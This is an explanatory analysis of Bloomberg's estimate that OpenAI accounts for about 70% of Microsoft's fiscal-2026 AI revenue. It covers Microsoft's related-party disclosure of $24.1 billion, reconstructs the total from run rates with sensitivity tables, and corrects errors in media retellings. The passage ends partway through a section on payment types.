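# How much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI: judging the 70% estimate

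## What was reported in August 2026, and how money passes between the two companies

Microsoft sells software and rents out computing power over the internet. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of its largest customers, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company. On 5 August 2026 the news agency Bloomberg published an estimate that OpenAI accounted for "more than half, and likely about 70%" of Microsoft's AI sales in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June. Zitron quotes the wording and the method in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, a newsletter article hostile to AI spending in general.

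The 70% estimate divides Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI by its total AI revenue, but Microsoft published only the first figure for the year. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it had filed with the US securities regulator a week earlier, gives revenue from OpenAI as $24.1 billion. Microsoft has put a figure on its whole AI business only twice, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, and did not update it in July. Bloomberg therefore estimated the total at roughly $34 billion, and any error in that estimate also affects the 70%.

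This was the first time Microsoft had published the total amount it earns from OpenAI. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher cited by The Next Web, suggested that the disclosure may be related to OpenAI's plans to go public.

Other outlets soon repeated the estimate. Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft filings suggest "around 70%" of its AI revenue is concentrated entirely on OpenAI*, is easy to misread. The word "entirely" can only apply to the 70%, because Bloomberg's total leaves about $10 billion of AI revenue from everyone else.

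### Fiscal years and run rates

Microsoft's fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. If a customer paid $1 billion a month throughout 2025 and $2 billion a month from January 2026, it would pay $12 billion in calendar 2025 and $18 billion in Microsoft's fiscal 2026.

Microsoft has put a number on its AI business twice, and both times it gave a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. If a business takes in $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion in four successive quarters, its revenue for the year is $10 billion, but its run rate at the end is $16 billion, four times the last quarter. Microsoft's latest run rate was about $37 billion, for the quarter to March 2026, up 123% on a year earlier. Dividing a year's actual payments from OpenAI by a run rate would not give OpenAI's share of that year's revenue, so Bloomberg first had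 to convert the run rate into a yearly total.

### The two companies and their partnership

Microsoft told investors on its July results call that it took in more than $331 billion in fiscal 2026, up 18%. It reports this revenue in three segments. The first covers office software, LinkedIn and business programs. The second, Intelligent Cloud, covers the cloud service Azure, the programmers' site GitHub and server software. The third covers Windows, Xbox, devices and search advertising. The growth is mostly in the cloud. In the June quarter, revenue from Azure and other cloud services rose 43%, while revenue fell 7% for Windows and devices and 10% for Xbox content and services (Microsoft, 2026).

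Microsoft's accounts show growth for Azure and LinkedIn but have no segment or line for AI. A subscription to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, counts as office software, and what an AI developer pays to rent chips counts as Azure revenue. "AI business" is Microsoft's label for a total that spans these categories, and the company does not publish exactly what it includes.

OpenAI's business is narrower. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and it sells software developers access to its models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It also has a platform called Frontier, where companies build and manage teams of AI agents. All of this takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, mostly on specialised chips.

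The two companies have worked together since 2019, at first as research partners, according to a joint statement that OpenAI (2026) published in February. Microsoft committed $13 billion in funding. For three years it was also the only cloud provider that sold OpenAI's language models to other businesses, though Muppidi and Holmes report in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology* that businesses bought more access directly from OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the partners signed a new agreement. Microsoft's stake was about 27% around the end of that year, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026), a summary of a quarterly filing, and had fallen to about 25% by June 2026 as OpenAI took money from other investors. In the February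 statement, published the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, the companies said Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology remained exclusive. They changed this in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one as well, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

### Who pays whom

Money and rights pass between the companies in both directions:

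- OpenAI pays Microsoft for compute on Azure. Nayar (2026), in *Microsoft’s OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years*, puts this spending at about $23 billion from 2023 to 2025.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a revenue share, a percentage of its own sales. Windows Report's *Here’s How Much Microsoft is Reportedly Earning from OpenAI Investment* gives the rate as about 20%. The April 2026 terms put a cap on these payments.
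- Microsoft has paid cash into OpenAI as an investor: $11.9 billion of the promised $13.0 billion by 30 June 2026.
- Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI. When their recorded value changes, Microsoft books a gain or a loss, which stays outside revenue.
- Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own products and sells access to them. Its customers pay for this, not OpenAI.
- Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a revenue share as well. The April 2026 terms ended that.

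The $24.1 billion covers both OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft and the revenue share. *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed this. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* also lists "model development costs" among OpenAI's payments. Microsoft's filing does not break the sum down.

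The two kinds of payment can add up to more than OpenAI's own revenue. Suppose OpenAI collects $100 from its subscribers, owes Microsoft 20% of that, or $20, and spends $90 on Azure. Microsoft then records $110 of revenue from OpenAI. OpenAI has to raise the other $10, plus the money for wages and all its other expenses, from investors.

Microsoft is one of those investors, so some commentators call the revenue circular. A note under Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* says that the seller finances part of its own sales. That is right in principle, but the amounts are small next to the revenue. Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion by the end of December 2025 and $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026, so roughly $0.2 billion of new cash went to OpenAI in those six months. The $11.9 billion total is less than half the revenue Microsoft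 recorded from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone. Most of the money for that year's bills must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other backers.

### What the 70% measures

Bloomberg's percentage measures customer concentration, meaning that about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. It doesn't measure how many of Microsoft's products run on OpenAI's models. When a law firm pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, the model that drafts its letters may well be OpenAI's, but the law firm pays the bill, so the money presumably counts towards Microsoft's AI total and not towards the $24.1 billion.

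The two kinds of dependence can change separately, and even in opposite directions. If OpenAI moved half its computing to Amazon, the 70% would fall, but every Copilot product could keep using OpenAI's models. If Microsoft replaced those models with its own throughout Office, that would not change OpenAI's Azure bill. Several of the August articles treated the two as the same thing. The Next Web put the estimate beside a memo in which Jay Parikh, who runs a Microsoft engineering group, told staff to default to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when they use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and called the memo a sign of "the same dependence". The memo is decent evidence that Microsoft relies on OpenAI as a supplier, but it is not evidence of how much OpenAI pays Microsoft.

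The 70% estimate refers only to Microsoft's AI revenue. Zitron calculates that the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion for fiscal 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, about 11% of the company's revenue for the quarter. This was more than Microsoft made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licences and Surface devices. In fiscal 2026, OpenAI had brought in an average of about $6 billion a quarter. The September quarter belongs to fiscal 2027, so the August estimate doesn't include it.

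### Errors in the retellings

Anyone who looks the estimate up will mostly find retellings, and several contain mistakes that change its meaning.

Some reports get the dates wrong. 杨 starts with the correct year but later assigns the $24.1 billion from OpenAI to the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, instead of June 2026, and the $37 billion run rate to the March quarter of 2025, instead of 2026. The second error is easy to catch because Microsoft's earlier AI run rate, more than $13 billion, was for the quarter to December 2024. The business would have had to nearly triple in three months, rather than the actual fifteen.

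A smaller error is the date of Microsoft's $37 billion announcement. The Decoder says Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the figure in late March, but it covers the quarter that ended on 31 March, and companies report a quarter's results after it ends. Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft reported growth "for March", and The Next Web changed this to "in March".

The $24.1 billion is Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, but a Chinese news flash, 东方财富网's *微软的最新披露显示其人工智能销售主要来自OpenAI* (2026), gives it as OpenAI's own revenue, as does Newsquawk's summary. The news flash went out at 02:08 on 6 August in Beijing (the afternoon of 5 August in New York). The distinction matters for judging whether OpenAI can afford its bills, because a customer's spending can differ greatly from its income.

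Windows Central, by contrast, underestimates OpenAI's income, putting it at $2–5 billion a year. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year, about 16% more than in all of 2024. That puts 2024 at about $3.7 billion, so Windows Central's range would have been about right two years earlier. Windows Central also attributes the 65 to 70% entirely to OpenAI's use of chips and infrastructure, which leaves out the revenue share.

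Zitron quotes Bloomberg accurately but then goes further, claiming "70% or more". He argues that a run rate may come from one unusually good month, in which case the real AI total would be lower and OpenAI's share of it higher. This is possible, but it is a conjecture about a number Microsoft has not published. His stronger charge, that Microsoft spent about $270 billion on capital projects "to prop up a single client", does not follow from the filing. That figure is Microsoft's entire capital expenditure since the start of 2022, which covers data centres and chips for all its customers, including OpenAI. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in fiscal 2026.

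The most common mistake is attributing the 70% estimate to Microsoft. Newsquawk wrote in its headline that Microsoft "says" its AI sales mostly come from OpenAI. The Next Web correctly calls the 70% "an estimate, not a hard number", but some paragraphs later writes that "the filing says roughly 70%". Microsoft's filing gives the $24.1 billion figure but no percentage.

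## Finding the amount Microsoft records from OpenAI

Microsoft gives the $24.1 billion figure on page 60 of its annual report, in Note 1, which describes the company's accounting policies. The figure is easy to miss because it isn't in the income statement on page 50 or in the table on page 85 that splits revenue by product.

The paragraph is under the heading "Investments" and mostly covers Microsoft's shareholding: the October 2025 agreement, the 25% stake, the money paid in so far and the method for calculating gains and losses. In the only sentence about sales, Microsoft reports revenue of $24.1 billion from "commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments", and adds that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion on 30 June.

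The notes are part of the financial statements, so the auditor's opinion covers them. Deloitte & Touche signed that opinion on 29 July 2026 and found that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" Microsoft's results. This makes the $24.1 billion figure more reliable than the AI run rates Microsoft announces with its quarterly results, which are unaudited.

The amount Microsoft records from OpenAI is revenue, which can differ from the cash it received during the year. When a customer pays for cloud services by use, Microsoft records the revenue as the customer uses them, even if the bill is still unpaid at year-end.

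### The related-party rule

Microsoft states why it published the number. US companies prepare their accounts under the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), and section 850 covers related parties. These are people or companies, such as directors and subsidiaries, tied so closely to the reporting company that they might deal with each other on terms strangers would not accept.

A company is also a related party if the reporting company uses the equity method to account for its stake in that company. An investor uses this method when it has significant influence over another company but doesn't control it. Accountants normally presume significant influence when the investor holds at least 20% of the votes. The investor records its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own accounts, but not the other company's sales and costs. Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake in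 OpenAI.

ASC 850 requires a company to describe its material dealings with a related party, meaning those large enough to matter to an investor. The company must also give the dollar amount of these dealings for each year its income statement covers, and the sums still owed at the end of the year. Microsoft cites ASC 850 before giving the revenue and the unpaid balance.

The $24.1 billion counts as revenue only because Microsoft's accounts treat OpenAI as a separate company. Microsoft has to disclose the amount because the two are not fully independent. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, this revenue would disappear from its accounts, because a group of companies can't count sales between its own members, such as OpenAI's Azure bill. Microsoft would instead report what ChatGPT's subscribers pay.

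### The 10% rule for large customers

Under a different standard, ASC 280, a company must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, along with the amount and the segments that earned it. It doesn't have to name the customer.

This rule did not apply in fiscal 2026. Microsoft's revenue was $331.8 billion, so a customer would have had to bring in about $33.2 billion to trigger it, and OpenAI fell $9.1 billion short. Microsoft states in Note 18 that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026.

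The statement is accurate, but a reader who looked only at Note 18 would have found no sign of dependence on OpenAI. The related-party rule does not use a fixed percentage. It also requires a description of the relationship, which would have been hard for Microsoft to give without naming OpenAI.

### The figure for July to September 2026

The $10 billion that Bishop reports for July to September 2026 comes from Microsoft's next quarterly report (Form 10-Q). Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter was $92.3 billion, according to its earnings press release, *FY27 Q1*. OpenAI accounted for about 10.8% of that, above the 10% threshold.

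The major-customer rule applies to full years, so one quarter above 10% of revenue doesn't trigger it. Fiscal 2027 could be close, though. If Microsoft's revenue grew 19% over the whole year, as it did in the September quarter, it would reach about $395 billion, and the threshold would be $39.5 billion. Four quarters at $10 billion from OpenAI would total $40 billion. Unless OpenAI's spending falls or Microsoft's other revenue grows faster, the next annual report will probably have to disclose a customer above 10%, the first since at least fiscal 2024.

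The annual report doesn't divide the $24.1 billion by quarter. Comparing the September 2026 quarter's $10 billion with the fiscal 2026 average of about $6 billion exaggerates the latest jump if revenue was already climbing during the year. If revenue from OpenAI grew by the same percentage every quarter until it reached $10 billion, the four quarters of fiscal 2026 would have brought in about $4.2 billion, $5.3 billion, $6.5 billion and $8.1 billion, a rise of roughly 24% each time. The September 2026 quarter would then be more than double the one a year earlier. Actual growth was surely less even, since data centres come into service in large blocks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the pace.

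### Why the figure appeared only in July 2026

The OpenAI figures in Microsoft's earlier reports concerned its investment in the company. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its investments in OpenAI had reduced net income by $3.1 billion in the September quarter, compared with $523 million a year earlier. For the following quarter it reported that they had increased net income by $7.6 billion.

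Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* describes a $4.7 billion loss from OpenAI in fiscal 2025, which Microsoft had reported under other expenses. The article also reports an estimate that OpenAI itself lost $11.5 billion in the September 2025 quarter. Dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion by its 27% stake gives the same number. The division is rough because Microsoft calculates its share from what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and this may not match its percentage of the shares. Even an exact calculation would show only OpenAI's losses, not how much OpenAI was buying from Microsoft.

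Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March was the last report before the change. Its paragraph on OpenAI resembles the later one, covering the partnership, the October 2025 agreement, the equity method, Microsoft's stake of about 27% and the $11.8 billion of funding it had paid in. It omits the revenue from OpenAI, the unpaid balance and the reference to ASC 850, all of which Microsoft added in July.

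The related-party rule explains why Microsoft had to disclose the revenue at some point, but not the date. The core of the rule goes back to 1982, and OpenAI had been an equity-method investment for some time by March 2026. Microsoft attributes its OpenAI losses of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 mainly to an equity-method investment. The restructuring of October 2025 doesn't explain the date either, since the March report came after it.

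Microsoft may have judged the earlier amounts too small to be material. This is plausible for fiscal 2025 and before, and it would explain why the annual report gives revenue from OpenAI only for 2026, even though it gives income statements and OpenAI investment results for three years. If the 2025 revenue had been material, the standard would have required Microsoft to disclose it too.

However, materiality is a poor explanation for the March report. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the nine months to March was about $16 billion under the steady-growth assumption, or about $18 billion if it was flat through the year. That is roughly 7% of Microsoft's $241.8 billion total for those months, about the same share as for the full year, so it is hard to see why it would be immaterial in April and material in July.

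The shorter format of quarterly reports did not prevent Microsoft from disclosing the revenue, since it did so in its September 2026 quarterly report. US rules let a company leave out notes that would largely repeat its last annual report, and Microsoft tells readers to use the March report together with the annual report for fiscal 2025. But that annual report had no full figure for OpenAI, so a figure in the March report would not have been a repeat. Microsoft's approach seems to have changed between April and July.

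Usvyatsky suggests a link to OpenAI's planned listing, which would explain such a change. 杨 doesn't give the reasoning, but the likely reason is disclosure. A company that lists its shares in the United States has to publish audited accounts that follow the same related-party rule, and an owner with more than 10% of the votes normally counts as a related party. OpenAI would therefore probably have to publish what it pays Microsoft, and investors would compare the two companies' accounts. Microsoft would have good reason to publish its own figure first, or at least to stop relying on a judgement that OpenAI's prospectus could make look odd.

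This remains a conjecture. Microsoft gives ASC 850 as its reason and doesn't mention a listing in the paragraph. Both explanations could be true, because the rule requires the disclosure and a coming listing would make it riskier to interpret that requirement loosely. It is also possible that Microsoft or its auditor looked at the size of the amount while preparing the annual accounts and decided that it now had to be disclosed. Nothing published so far rules that out.

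### What the amount includes and leaves out

Microsoft's wording covers revenue from transactions with OpenAI, so what matters is who pays.

| Item | In the $24.1 billion? | Where it appears in the fiscal 2026 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft, mostly compute | Yes | Revenue |
| OpenAI's revenue share | Yes | Revenue |
| Gains on Microsoft's OpenAI shares | No | Other income, below operating profit |
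| Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions | No | Revenue, Productivity and Business Processes |
| GitHub Copilot subscriptions | No | Revenue, Intelligent Cloud |
| OpenAI models sold to other Azure customers | No | Revenue, Intelligent Cloud |

The first row probably covers more than compute. Any Office licences OpenAI buys for its staff presumably count too, but they would be tiny compared with the cost of training models.

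The investment gains, a net $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, are large enough to cause confusion. They resulted mostly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft records them in other income, with items such as interest and currency effects.

Microsoft's adjusted profits can mislead in the opposite direction. For the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft reported net income of $36.6 billion, and $36.4 billion after excluding the "impact from investments in OpenAI". The adjustment removes only a $207 million gain on the investment. Both figures still include whatever Microsoft earned on its $10 billion of sales to OpenAI, so the second is not Microsoft's profit without OpenAI.

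In fiscal 2026, Microsoft reported Microsoft 365 Copilot and rented computing power in separate segments. Its press release for the September 2026 quarter puts both Azure and Microsoft 365 under "Agents and Infra", which had revenue of $76.8 billion, and everything else under "Devices and Consumer". This makes the top-level figures less useful for separating OpenAI's computing bills from Copilot sales.

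Sales of OpenAI's models to other Azure customers are the hardest item to classify. Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model to sort customer emails. If the bank buys access directly from OpenAI, and OpenAI runs the model on Azure, OpenAI pays Microsoft for the computing and also owes it a share of the bank's fee. Both payments count towards the $24.1 billion. If the bank buys the same model through Azure, it pays Microsoft directly and that payment doesn't count, even though the model may run in the same data centre.

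Until April 2026 Microsoft also owed OpenAI a revenue share, and it isn't stated whether the $24.1 billion is before or after those payments. It is probably before, because Microsoft generally treats royalties as a cost rather than deducting them from revenue.

The bank's choice also affects how the figure changes over time. If many companies moved from OpenAI's own service to Azure's, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI would fall and its revenue from other customers would rise, even if those companies kept using the same models.

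## Calculating OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue

Bloomberg derived its $34 billion total for Microsoft's AI revenue from the run rate that Microsoft announced in April 2026.

### Rebuilding Bloomberg's total

Bloomberg assumed that the AI business kept growing at 123% a year, the rate Microsoft (2026) gave in its press release for the March quarter. The passage Zitron quotes includes this assumption and the result, but not the steps in between. The reconstruction below reaches the same total, though Bloomberg may have calculated it differently.

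1. A run rate of $37 billion a year is $9.25 billion a quarter. This is the figure for January to March 2026.
2. Growth of 123% means that revenue was 2.23 times as high as a year earlier. If it grew by the same percentage every quarter, the quarterly factor is the fourth root of 2.23, which is about 1.222. That is growth of 22.2% a quarter.
3. Dividing $9.25 billion by 1.222 gives $7.6 billion for October to December 2025, and dividing again gives $6.2 billion for July to September 2025. Multiplying $9.25 billion by 1.222 gives $11.3 billion for April to June 2026.
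4. The four quarters add up to $34.3 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that.

Only the March figure comes from Microsoft, and the other three depend on the assumption of steady growth. The earlier run rate that 杨 cites, $13 billion for the quarter to December 2024, supports that assumption. Growing from $13 billion to $37 billion in five quarters requires an average of 23% a quarter, almost the same as the 22% in the reconstruction. Using 23% would lower the year's total by less than $0.1 billion.

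### How much the assumptions matter

The growth rate has little effect on the result. The March quarter is the third of the fiscal year, so faster growth makes the June quarter larger but the first two quarters smaller, and these changes mostly cancel out. At 15% a quarter, the year's total would be $34.9 billion and OpenAI's share 69%. At 30% a quarter, the total would be $33.9 billion and the share 71%. For any steady rate between no growth and a doubling every quarter, the share stays between 65% and 72%.

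Dividing $24.1 billion by the run rate also gives 65%, but this treats every quarter as if it had been as large as the March quarter. Zitron does this calculation too and gets 64.8%, slightly below the correct 65.1%. The shortcut comes fairly close to 70% because it overstates the first two quarters and understates the June quarter, and these errors partly offset each other.

Looking at the March quarter alone avoids extrapolating the AI total but requires a guess about OpenAI's quarterly payments. If the payments were level all year, they were about $6.0 billion in the March quarter, or 65% of the $9.25 billion in AI revenue. If they grew steadily towards the $10 billion of the September 2026 quarter, they were about $6.5 billion, or 70%.

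Uneven growth could move the result further. The June quarter is the largest in the reconstruction, and it came after Microsoft's last AI figure. If AI revenue had stayed at $9.25 billion in that quarter, the year's total would be $32.3 billion and OpenAI's share 75%. Microsoft's July results make this unlikely, because growth in Azure and other cloud services rose from 40% in the March quarter to 43%, and paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats rose from over 20 million to over 30 million. AI revenue may well have grown faster than the reconstruction assumes. If it reached $13 billion in the June quarter, OpenAI's share for the year would be 67%.

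Zitron objects that the run rate may be one month's revenue multiplied by twelve rather than one quarter's multiplied by four. On Microsoft's April results call (Microsoft, 2026), Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the run rate had passed $37 billion "this quarter", which is compatible with either method.

If Microsoft multiplied March's AI revenue by twelve, that month's revenue was about $3.1 billion. Growth of 123% a year is about 6.9% a month, so the fiscal year's total would be $32.1 billion and OpenAI's share would be 75%. If Microsoft used January's revenue instead, the later months would have been larger, so the total would be $36.7 billion and the share 66%. Zitron's reading supports a share above 70% only if the month was March or had unusually high revenue. A company that wants to show its latest growth would more naturally choose March, so 75% is a reasonable upper figure.

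| Assumption | AI revenue in fiscal 2026 | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate is March 2026 times twelve | $32.1 billion | 75% |
| No growth after the March quarter | $32.3 billion | 75% |
| Steady growth of 22.2% a quarter (the reconstruction) | $34.3 billion | 70% |
| The same growth, with a run rate of $38 billion | $35.2 billion | 68% |
| Run rate is January 2026 times twelve | $36.7 billion | 66% |
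| Run rate treated as the year's revenue | $37.0 billion | 65% |
| Total needed for a share of exactly half | $48.2 billion | 50% |

The table includes a run rate of $38 billion because Microsoft said only that the figure had "surpassed" $37 billion.

None of these variations brings the share near half. It would fall below half only if Microsoft's AI revenue had exceeded $48.2 billion. The first three quarters of the reconstruction add up to $23.0 billion, so the June quarter would have needed more than $25 billion, about 2.7 times as much as the March quarter. Azure's entire revenue that quarter was $29.4 billion, according to The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026). This explains why Bloomberg could write "more than half" without a qualifier but put "likely" before the 70%.

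### What Microsoft counts as its AI business

These calculations all assume that the whole $24.1 billion belongs to the business with the $37 billion run rate, but Microsoft hasn't said that it does.

Microsoft has said more about the size of its "AI business" than about what it includes. It gave the $13 billion run rate as a total, without listing products. On the call for the December 2025 quarter, Satya Nadella told investors that the AI business was already larger than some of the company's biggest franchises. He didn't name those franchises, so the comparison can't be used to check the reconstructed $7.6 billion for that quarter.

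In the April press release and in Hood's remarks, the $37 billion was an annual revenue run rate, but Nadella called it "ARR" on the call. ARR usually stands for annual recurring revenue, which counts subscriptions and similar continuing contracts but not one-off sales. Nadella was probably using the term loosely. If not, the $37 billion could leave out some non-recurring AI revenue.

Later on the same call, Hood said Azure had done better than expected because customers had used more of "both AI and non-AI services". Microsoft therefore seems to sort Azure's revenue by the type of service, not the type of customer. If so, some of what OpenAI buys may fall outside the AI business.

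OpenAI buys more from Microsoft than access to the specialised chips that run its models. In July, Nadella named OpenAI among the customers using Azure machines built on Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processor, and said that ChatGPT used Web IQ, a Microsoft service that supplies AI agents with information from the web. Spending on Web IQ would presumably count as AI revenue, but spending on ordinary processors, storage and databases might not.

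The revenue share is harder to classify. OpenAI pays it out of AI sales, but Microsoft isn't selling an AI service in return, so Microsoft could reasonably include it in its AI business or leave it out.

If some of OpenAI's payments lie outside the AI business, the 70% is too high. If, for example, $4 billion of them do, OpenAI accounts for $20.1 billion of the $34.3 billion in revenue from the AI business as Microsoft defines it, or 59%. A broader total that includes everything OpenAI buys would be $38.3 billion, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be 63% of it.

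OpenAI would supply less than half of Microsoft's AI revenue only if about $7 billion of its payments, or 29%, were for things outside the AI business. Office licences and a few databases could not add up to that much. The revenue share and general-purpose computing together might come closer. Defining AI revenue to include computing for running finished models but not for training new ones might also come closer, since training is a large part of what an AI developer buys.

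In the extreme case, Microsoft's AI revenue figure would exclude revenue from OpenAI. The $34.3 billion would then all come from other customers, and OpenAI would supply $24.1 billion of a combined $58.4 billion, or 41%. Microsoft's statements don't rule this out, but it is very unlikely. Microsoft announced the run rate to show investors how large its AI business had become, and it would have had little reason to leave out its biggest AI customer.

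The 70% would instead be too low if Microsoft's AI revenue figure included payments for older software. AI features are often bundled with such software, and Microsoft has to decide how much of the bundle's price to count as AI revenue. If $3 billion of the $34.3 billion were payment for that software, OpenAI's share of the rest would be 77%. This problem will probably grow because of E7, a bundle that combines Copilot with security and office products. E7 went on sale only in the June quarter, too late to affect the $37 billion figure, but it had millions of paid seats by October. Any new AI total will depend partly on how Microsoft divides E7's price.

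The 70% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The $24.1 billion includes all of OpenAI's payments, even any for services that Microsoft doesn't class as AI, and bundling had less time to inflate the AI total.

### The September 2026 quarter

Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI for July to September 2026, but it has apparently published no new AI total to compare with that figure. On the October earnings call, Nadella and Hood described growth in Azure, Copilot and Foundry (Microsoft's service for building applications on AI models), but gave no combined AI figure in their prepared remarks (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

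The April run rate therefore has to be projected forward two more quarters. Multiplying $9.25 billion by 1.222 twice gives $13.8 billion for the September quarter, and $10 billion is about 72% of that.

This figure is much less reliable than the 70% for the fiscal year. The yearly sum includes quarters on both sides of March, so an error in the growth rate largely cancels out. For a single quarter six months after March, the error compounds instead:

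| Growth in AI revenue per quarter | AI revenue, July to September 2026 | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $12.2 billion | 82% |
| 22.2% | $13.8 billion | 72% |
| 30% | $15.6 billion | 64% |

The October results point towards faster growth. Azure's revenue rose 48% on a year earlier, compared with 42% in the June quarter on the same definition. This isn't conclusive, because Azure's growth includes OpenAI's own spending. Foundry is better evidence, since its revenue comes from customers building their own applications. It more than tripled in the year to September, after more than doubling in the year to June. But Microsoft doesn't publish this revenue in dollars, so its effect on the total is unknown.

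The rise from 70% to 72% is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so OpenAI's share may have risen, stayed level or fallen slightly.

### OpenAI's share of Azure and of total revenue

OpenAI accounts for a much smaller share of Microsoft's larger totals. Microsoft publishes these totals, unlike the AI total, so the percentages don't depend on a run rate.

| Compared with | Fiscal 2026 | July to September 2026 |
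| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's total revenue | 7.3% of $331.8 billion | 10.8% of $92.3 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud | At most 11% of $214 billion | At most 16% of $63.9 billion |
| Azure | At most 24% of $101.9 billion | At most 30% of $33.2 billion |

The shares of total revenue are exact apart from rounding, because everything OpenAI pays is part of Microsoft's total revenue. The shares of Azure revenue are upper bounds, because they count the full $10 billion as Azure revenue. Microsoft doesn't say whether it records OpenAI's revenue-share payments under Azure, and OpenAI may also buy products outside Azure. If $2 billion belonged elsewhere, OpenAI's share of Azure revenue in the September quarter would be 24% instead of 30%.

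In July, Hood told investors that nearly 90% of the year's Microsoft Cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models. Those developers therefore accounted for a little over 10%, or at least $21.4 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be 11.3% of Microsoft Cloud revenue, so the two disclosures are consistent if OpenAI accounted for nearly all of the revenue from these developers. If others such as Anthropic spent more than a small amount, some of OpenAI's payments must fall outside Microsoft Cloud.

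eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* points out that Microsoft Cloud is a broad category. It includes business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 as well as Azure, so the 90% doesn't show how concentrated Azure is. If the $21.4 billion were all Azure revenue, it would be 21% of Azure's total for the year, about twice its share of Microsoft Cloud.

OpenAI accounts for a larger share of Azure's growth than of its revenue. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026 came from OpenAI, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. A rough calculation supports this. Azure's revenue grew 41% to $101.9 billion, an increase of about $30 billion. If OpenAI's payments had been rising by about 24% a quarter since before the fiscal year began, they would have grown from roughly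 $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026. That $14 billion increase is 47% of Azure's growth, assuming all of it counted as Azure revenue.

#### How the new segments affect comparisons

These Azure percentages could not be calculated before September 2026, because Microsoft published Azure's quarterly growth rate but not its quarterly revenue. It then began to report Azure's revenue in dollars, along with its two new segments. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports the first regular figure, $33.17 billion for the September quarter.

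Microsoft also narrowed what counts as Azure, according to The Next Web (2026). GitHub Copilot seems to be one of the products that moved. In July, Hood mentioned it among the reasons for growth in "Azure and other cloud services", but in October discussed it under Microsoft 365. Taking a product out of Azure lowers Azure's revenue and so raises OpenAI's share of it, even if OpenAI pays the same amount.

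The change looks modest so far, with June-quarter growth at 43% under the old definition and 42% under the new one. Techzine reports that Microsoft restated two years of figures to match the new structure, so OpenAI's share of Azure can be compared across that period. The 24% for fiscal 2026 and the 30% for the September quarter both use the new definition, so neither is comparable with a dollar figure calculated from the older growth rates.

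OpenAI's $10 billion is at most 13% of revenue from Agents and Infra, but that segment is too broad to show much about AI. In a presentation quoted in *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*, Nadella promised to report quarterly revenue for each key business. He gave Azure, Microsoft 365 cloud, industry solutions and advertising as examples, but not the AI business.

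## Separating computing bills, revenue share and investment gains

Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, wants to know how much of the $24.1 billion comes from selling services to OpenAI and how much is a benefit of Microsoft's own investment. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the more of it that comes from services, "the more favorably I'm going to look at it".

Microsoft records gains on its OpenAI shares outside revenue, so they can't be part of the answer. The revenue share is the only part of the $24.1 billion that resembles an investment return, because Microsoft doesn't have to supply anything extra for each payment. Answering Ader means estimating the revenue share and subtracting it from the total.

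### What each kind of payment costs Microsoft

To sell compute, Microsoft has to buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity. According to its annual report, Microsoft spreads the cost of servers and network equipment over two to six years. If OpenAI stopped renting those machines after one year, Microsoft would still bear the rest of their cost. The revenue share has almost no direct cost, so nearly all of it is profit.

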